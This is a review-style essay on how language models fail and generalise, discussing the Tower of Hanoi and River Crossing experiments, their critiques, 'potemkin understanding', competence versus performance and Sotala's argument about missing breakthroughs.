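Many safeguards against human error depend on knowing where people go wrong. People who write professional exams test difficult cases and assume that candidates have basic skills. Senior staff spend more time reviewing the difficult parts of a junior colleague's work than the routine parts. If a model makes mistakes in the routine parts, a reviewer who works this way will spend too little time on them.

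Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (*Cognitive Dark Matter*, 2026) argue that intuitions about how an AI system's abilities carry over from one task to another are badly wrong, and that systems with unpredictable failures are hard to fit into human social networks. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web app for practising simple chess endgames. The models could program a board with movable pieces, but often set up illegal positions on it. The researchers write that a novice programmer might struggle to program the board, but would at least check that the app could serve its purpose. They call such errors "alien", though they didn't give the task to any novices.

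Getting a second opinion is another common safeguard, but it works best when the two opinions are independent, and a model's errors often repeat. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models gave the wrong car-wash advice in all ten runs. If errors instead changed at random from run to run, a model with a 5% error rate that was asked each of the 1,000 questions twice would get both answers wrong on only 2.5 questions on average (0.05² × 1,000). The user could find most other errors by checking the roughly 95 questions where one answer was right and the other wrong.

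A different model may make the same mistake too. Studdiford and Lupyan found that errors on their everyday scenes were very consistent across the models they tested. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of other models. That might make it useful for a second opinion, but the low overlap may reflect its better score more than any difference in the kinds of tasks it failed. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of tasks that both models failed by the number that at least one failed. Claude failed 45.2% of the tasks, so its overlap with a model that failed 80% could be at most 0.57, even if that model failed every task Claude did. Two models that each failed 80% would have an overlap of at least 0.60.

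People's errors are also hard to predict. In Studdiford and Lupyan's scene about the stove, replacing the coffee with soup was enough to make people answer incorrectly, so success on one version was a poor guide to success on the other. Few people would have guessed this from reading the two scenes.

Mineault and colleagues also give figures that complicate their own argument. Recent models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time. For people, the fraction is about a twenty-fifth. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks lasting about 3.2 hours, while a person with the same success rate on 16-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 38 minutes. Mineault and colleagues see this as a human strength, since people can recover from mistakes and still finish very long tasks. But it also means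 that task length predicts a model's success better than a person's. If the human figure combines people with different levels of skill, it may exaggerate the difference.

None of these studies asked people to predict the failures of both a person and a model on the same questions, so they can't show which is harder to predict. A practical advantage of models is that a company can test one on thousands of its own routine questions before relying on it, which would be impossible with a new employee. The company can then check that a model that solves the hard cases also solves the easy ones, rather than assume it, but has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

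## What do the failures show about how models generalise?

A company can test a model on thousands of its own questions, but its staff will soon ask new ones. How well the model answers those depends on how it generalises, meaning how it applies what it learned in training to new cases. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about how models generalise from much the same failures.

### Patterns or rules?

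In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in June 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used new evidence from researchers at Apple to support an argument he has made since 1998. A system that has learned a rule can apply it to every case the rule covers. Neural networks do well within the range of their training data but tend to fail on out-of-distribution cases, which differ from that data in a way that matters to the task. Marcus infers that the networks match patterns and haven't learned the rule.

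Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
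| River Crossing | Get *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from one set of stacks into another | Grows roughly in step with *n* |

One method solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the others on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves,

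M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1

Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the work. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times per model, and a program checked every move. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without thinking mode. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. Thinking mode helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

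Two further results seem to support Marcus more directly. Putting the full method in the prompt didn't improve accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude could also make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### What survived the criticism

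The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shin (2025), a blog post also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, first cited the reply as research, then added a correction saying it was satire. Some of the reply's points are still sound.

The first version of Apple's paper included River Crossing puzzles that are impossible because a boat for three is too small for six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have been marked wrong. A reader of another critique noticed that Apple's appendix might imply a bigger boat for those sizes, but the main text gave three. The revised version drops these puzzles. The models were already failing with three pairs, so the impossible puzzles don't explain those failures.

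Lawsen also pointed to limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the solution for 12 discs (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, where a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models choose to stop early.

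Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, saw something similar when he repeated the experiment. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then write out an incorrect list of moves without reasoning about it. This is a simple explanation for the shorter reasoning, but it works less well for eight discs, where the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

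Could small errors have added up? Marcus reads Apple's graph as showing Claude at a little under 80% with seven discs and close to zero with eight. If every move carried the same risk, going from 127 moves to 255 would roughly square the success rate:

0.8² = 0.64

Claude should then have solved eight discs more than half the time. DeepSeek-R1 fits the explanation better. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which implies about 3% with nine, and its accuracy did collapse at nine. But models also failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, so the length of the solution can't fully explain the failures.

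In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. A correct program shows that a model can produce the right method, but not whether it worked the method out or recalled it. Familiarity might also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help. Chan thinks the models already knew it and only had trouble carrying it out. But when Shojaee and colleagues repeated that test with Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle, providing the method again made no difference.

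The River Crossing result seems most similar to the failures on altered puzzles, except that here familiar wording helps, because the familiar answer is still correct. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had rarely seen larger versions of the puzzle. Chan found plenty of solutions for three pairs online, under the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". When he used those names instead of actors and agents, models did much better. Sometimes they gave the right answer after their reasoning had failed to find it, which suggests they were recalling it.

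The criticism rules out the impossible puzzles and the largest towers as evidence, and it offers a good explanation for the drop in reasoning length. The remaining results are still evidence that reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, often couldn't carry out a procedure that was well within their limits, but four puzzles and a handful of models are not enough to establish a fundamental barrier.

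The experiment also doesn't show that the failures are inhuman, because no people took part. Chan writes that he couldn't produce 1,023 correct moves by hand either, and would write a script. Marcus concedes that many people go wrong with eight discs, but argues that they fail for lack of memory, which doesn't excuse a computer's failure. He wants artificial intelligence to combine human flexibility with the reliability of machines. That is a reasonable thing to want from a product, but whether a system meets that standard is a different question from whether it reasons.

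### Two weak premises

Testing the claim that models fail out of distribution requires knowing what was in the training data, and usually nobody outside the developer knows. No result can contradict the claim if researchers judge whether a case was familiar by whether the model succeeded, as the Apple researchers did when they inferred from failures on River Crossing that the puzzle must have been unfamiliar. The experiments that trained small models on known data avoid this problem. In those experiments, models memorised puzzles and got better at new ones at the same time.

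The other weak premise is that a reasoning system will apply a rule whatever the content. The people Studdiford and Lupyan tested often didn't. In the stove scene, they easily concluded that the soup was on the table when told it got colder, but frequently failed to conclude that it got colder when told it was on the table. Some defended their wrong answers. The researchers argue that, by this standard, people don't really reason either.

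They don't conclude that people lack abstract understanding, since the same person can step back and see the mistake. Their result weakens the case for concluding that a system cannot reason because an answer it gave depended on the content.

Correct answers don't show how a model generalises either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple paper with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It then describes work from the Santa Fe Institute in which such models used superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles designed to test reasoning.

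### Tests made for people

When a student defines a concept correctly, a teacher usually assumes that the student can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding.

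The argument has a formal version. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the correct judgment about whether *x* is an example of the concept, and let *f*(*x*) be the solver's judgment. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which this holds for every way a person might understand the concept:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\* everywhere

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers everything in *S* correctly but still gets some other *x* wrong. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

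One of the paper's examples is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to complete a poem that followed it, the model used a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether that word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. The researchers also tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models usually defined the concepts well but often failed to apply them.

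The assumption about people is weak, because they too can know a definition and fail to apply it. People who know the rule for even numbers can still mistake 798 for an odd one, and Studdiford and Lupyan note that many who correctly classify it as even call it "less even" than 400. No real set of questions is likely to be a perfect keystone, so it is more useful to compare how well a good definition predicts correct use in people and in models, which requires giving both the same tasks.

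Even if the argument is right, it only shows that an examiner can't treat a model's correct definition of a concept as evidence that the model can use it. The examiner can still test that use directly. The argument also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In the rhyme example, the model identified its own mistake, so it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when choosing the word.

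### Can a model fail at something it can do?

A fluent speaker can lose track of a long sentence and still know its grammar. Linguists call the knowledge "competence" and the behaviour "performance". In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, and argued that they should put both under similar constraints.

In earlier experiments on deeply nested sentences, people had received training before the test and models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

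Marcus writes that a bright seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But as a commenter on Chan's post objected, a child moves real discs and can see where they are, whereas the models had to write a complete, error-free list of moves in a set format. Many adults would struggle with the written task.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) describes a puzzle that a model could solve only when Sotala approached it in a certain way. Six named pieces sit on a three-by-three grid with three gaps, and the solver has to rearrange the pieces in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum.

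The true minimum is 15. Each move shifts one piece by one square, and the distances between the pieces' starting and final squares add up to

2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15

so no solution can be shorter, and an online solver found one of exactly that length. When Sotala first asked Claude how one would solve this type of puzzle in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual puzzle next, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

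His general question contained no information about the answer, so this is decent evidence that Claude had an ability it hadn't used. But that ability was writing a search program, so the result doesn't show that Claude could have kept track of the pieces in text.

To show that a model has an ability it failed to use, a change to the task should remove the suspected obstacle without making the problem easier or hinting at the answer. The change should also work on new questions. The retold puzzles come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The prompt that made Claude write down its task before answering the car-wash question does not meet them, because a correct description of the task nearly gives the answer away. Using the familiar names in River Crossing also falls short, since it may help the model recall a solution.

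Evidence from inside a model could help too. Studdiford and Lupyan found their relation heads by copying the activity of single attention heads between 2,730 pairs of scenes and measuring how the answer changed. Those heads show that the model had some abstract information, but having that information is not enough for competence. The evidence would be stronger if increasing the influence of those heads corrected wrong answers.

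Someone who attributes every success to competence and every failure to performance can defend any model against any evidence. The claim that a model failed despite being competent is testable only if they name the obstacle in advance and predict how the model will do without it.

### Is something basic missing?

In his April 2025 post, Sotala argues that failures like these show new breakthroughs are needed before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can deal with new problems about as broadly as people do. One would expect models to manage his examples, since they can do much harder things and must have trained on many similar tasks. If that training still doesn't carry over, he argues, they will also struggle with the truly new problems that AGI has to face.

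Sotala's examples include instructions and stories as well as puzzles. Claude and several GPT models kept asking more than one question at a time after he told them to ask exactly one. In a story, a character left an object in a jacket, hung the jacket in a closet, and later touched the object in her pocket. Claude also gave a toddler overly mature thoughts, although it could correct them when asked to rewrite the scene. Sotala thinks models use a standard template without checking whether it fits. He compares this to the time he decided to play a video game to pass the time during a power cut.

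One of his examples is debatable. He thought it made no sense for federal agents to pose as health inspectors, since they could use their own authority, but a commenter pointed out that law enforcement officers do sometimes pose as members of other agencies.

The most unusual part of his argument is that later success on the same examples would be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, because developers could easily train models on them. Whether that is right depends on a ratio:

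P(success | general ability) / P(success | no general ability)

Success provides essentially no evidence of general ability only in the extreme case where developers are certain to train on the examples. The probability of success is then close to 1 with or without general ability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1. If there is only a 20% chance that developers train on the examples, and a model without general ability would otherwise fail, the ratio is 1/0.2, and success multiplies the odds of general ability by five.

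The first successes came within weeks of the post. A commenter tried o4-mini on the sliding puzzle the day OpenAI released the model, also in April 2025, and it gave the right number of moves and a valid solution. The post was too recent for o4-mini to have trained on it. The model had probably written a search program, but Sotala replied that anything giving the right result counted as a success.

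One reply to the post argues that it is very hard to tell a basic inability from unreliability that will shrink as models improve. Tracking a game board, for instance, had been getting better from model to model. The commenter also recalls many claims about what language models could never do that the next models disproved. Other commenters questioned the comparison with people, who are also bad at applying what they learned in one setting to another. One of them, using only text, made a string of mistakes before finding the 15-move solution to the sliding puzzle.

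Sotala answered that he wasn't predicting failure on any particular task. He expected models to learn each published example and then show new, equally puzzling weaknesses elsewhere. In the post, he had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his assessment. He lowered that to 30% at most after working out how a model might learn general habits, such as checking whether anything it had written contradicted an earlier detail.

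He later added another example, in which he had asked Claude Opus 4 to check whether a coach's messages had at most ten sentences. The model repeatedly reported that messages with fewer than ten broke the rule.

New examples of failure can't confirm Sotala's view on their own. If a million people each try 100 new questions on a model that fails once in 100,000, they will find 1,000 failures to post. A better test is how often models fail on new, easy questions. If that rate stays high while scores on published questions approach 100%, Sotala is right. If it falls along with the published failures, either models never lacked the ingredient he thinks is missing, or they gained it without a recognisable breakthrough.

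Results so far are mixed. Google's newer model did much better than its predecessor on altered riddles, but OpenAI's did not. The best models came close to the human raters in tests of unstated conditions, though GPT-5.4 was not among them.

One of his forecasts has held up poorly. He expected models to keep improving at maths and programming, where developers can generate and check endless practice problems, but to produce few new results. Since then Claude has solved Knuth's open problem, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports breakthroughs on famous mathematical problems. These are new results by any ordinary standard. They are weaker evidence about his other forecast, that models would fail to generalise outside such fields.

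The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 come closer to testing whether a model can solve new problems, because each has its own rule. Qwen3.5-27B solves more of them than people do on one attempt. But the puzzles are public, so a model can practise on others of the same type. Sotala considers it more telling to test a model on a kind of puzzle that appeared after its training.

### A matter of degree

Chan treats reasoning as a matter of degree, while many of these arguments treat it as something a system either has or lacks. A learner with only a few examples may begin by memorising them, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and later learn deeper rules that work more widely. On this view, the question is how widely a model's habits work and where they fail. Subbarao Kambhampati, a critic of reasoning models whom Marcus cites, has said something similar. He thinks of these models as learning to approximate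 an algorithm over longer and longer stretches.

The report's experiments suggest a more specific version, in which models transfer what they have learned quite widely, but less reliably when a familiar form points to another answer. This differs from the other views in what it predicts when the wording and the rules of a puzzle change separately:

| | Familiar wording, original rules | New wording, original rules | Familiar wording, changed rules | New wording, changed rules |
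|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models only match familiar patterns | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Familiar wording hides a full ability | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Transfer is a matter of degree | Best | Worse | Worst | Better than with familiar wording |
| Results | GPT-4o: 58% | River Crossing: much worse than under its usual names | GPT-4o: 33% | GPT-4o: 52% |

GPT-4o did much better on the retold puzzles of Malek and colleagues, where the familiar wording was gone, but it still got nearly half of some very easy questions wrong. The improvement is evidence against pure pattern matching, and the remaining errors are evidence against a full ability hidden by the wording. The River Crossing result suggests the same, but it comes from different models and a harder puzzle, and Chan gives no scores for it.

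The table doesn't test the other two positions. If the potemkin argument is right, a correct definition will be a worse guide to correct use in models than in people. If Sotala is right, models will keep failing on new, easy questions. Either position could be true even if transfer is a matter of degree.

Transfer by degrees fits the most results partly because it is the least precise view. Almost any score between 0% and 100% is compatible with "some transfer". To be useful, the view has to predict how errors change as the familiar form gets stronger. There is some evidence that they change gradually, since models failed altered riddles more often the better they remembered the originals, and the preference for walking to the car wash weakened steadily with distance. Claude's sudden failure between seven and eight discs fits less well. Either Claude had stopped attempting the puzzle at eight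 discs, as Chan saw it do from nine, or some abilities stop abruptly.
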